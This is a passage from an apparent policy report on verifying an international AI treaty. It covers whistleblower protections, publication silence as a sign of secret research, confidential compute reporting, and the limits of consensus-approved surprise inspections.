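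Automation also removes some of the signs inspectors look for. A project that needs 30 people instead of 500 leaves fewer traces in hiring records and has fewer members who might report it. Scher and colleagues' draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that required their silence, but these protections help only if someone inside the project comes forward.

A sudden stop in publishing can be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, suspected a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin. If an agreement required AI researchers to publish, a group that suddenly stopped would stand out in the same way. A research ban would remove this warning sign because no one would be publishing.

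The most useful signs require access to the lab. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for companies to confidentially report sensitive figures, such as how they use compute and how much they involve AI in major decisions. These reports would help a government understand its own companies, but a rival government would want its own inspectors to check the figures, and a government running a covert project would not report it.

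The draft treaty provides for surprise inspections of undeclared sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's executive council, and could face up to 20 inspections a year. If the 125 suspicious sites in the earlier example of false alarms were all in one country, inspecting them at that rate would take more than six years. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.
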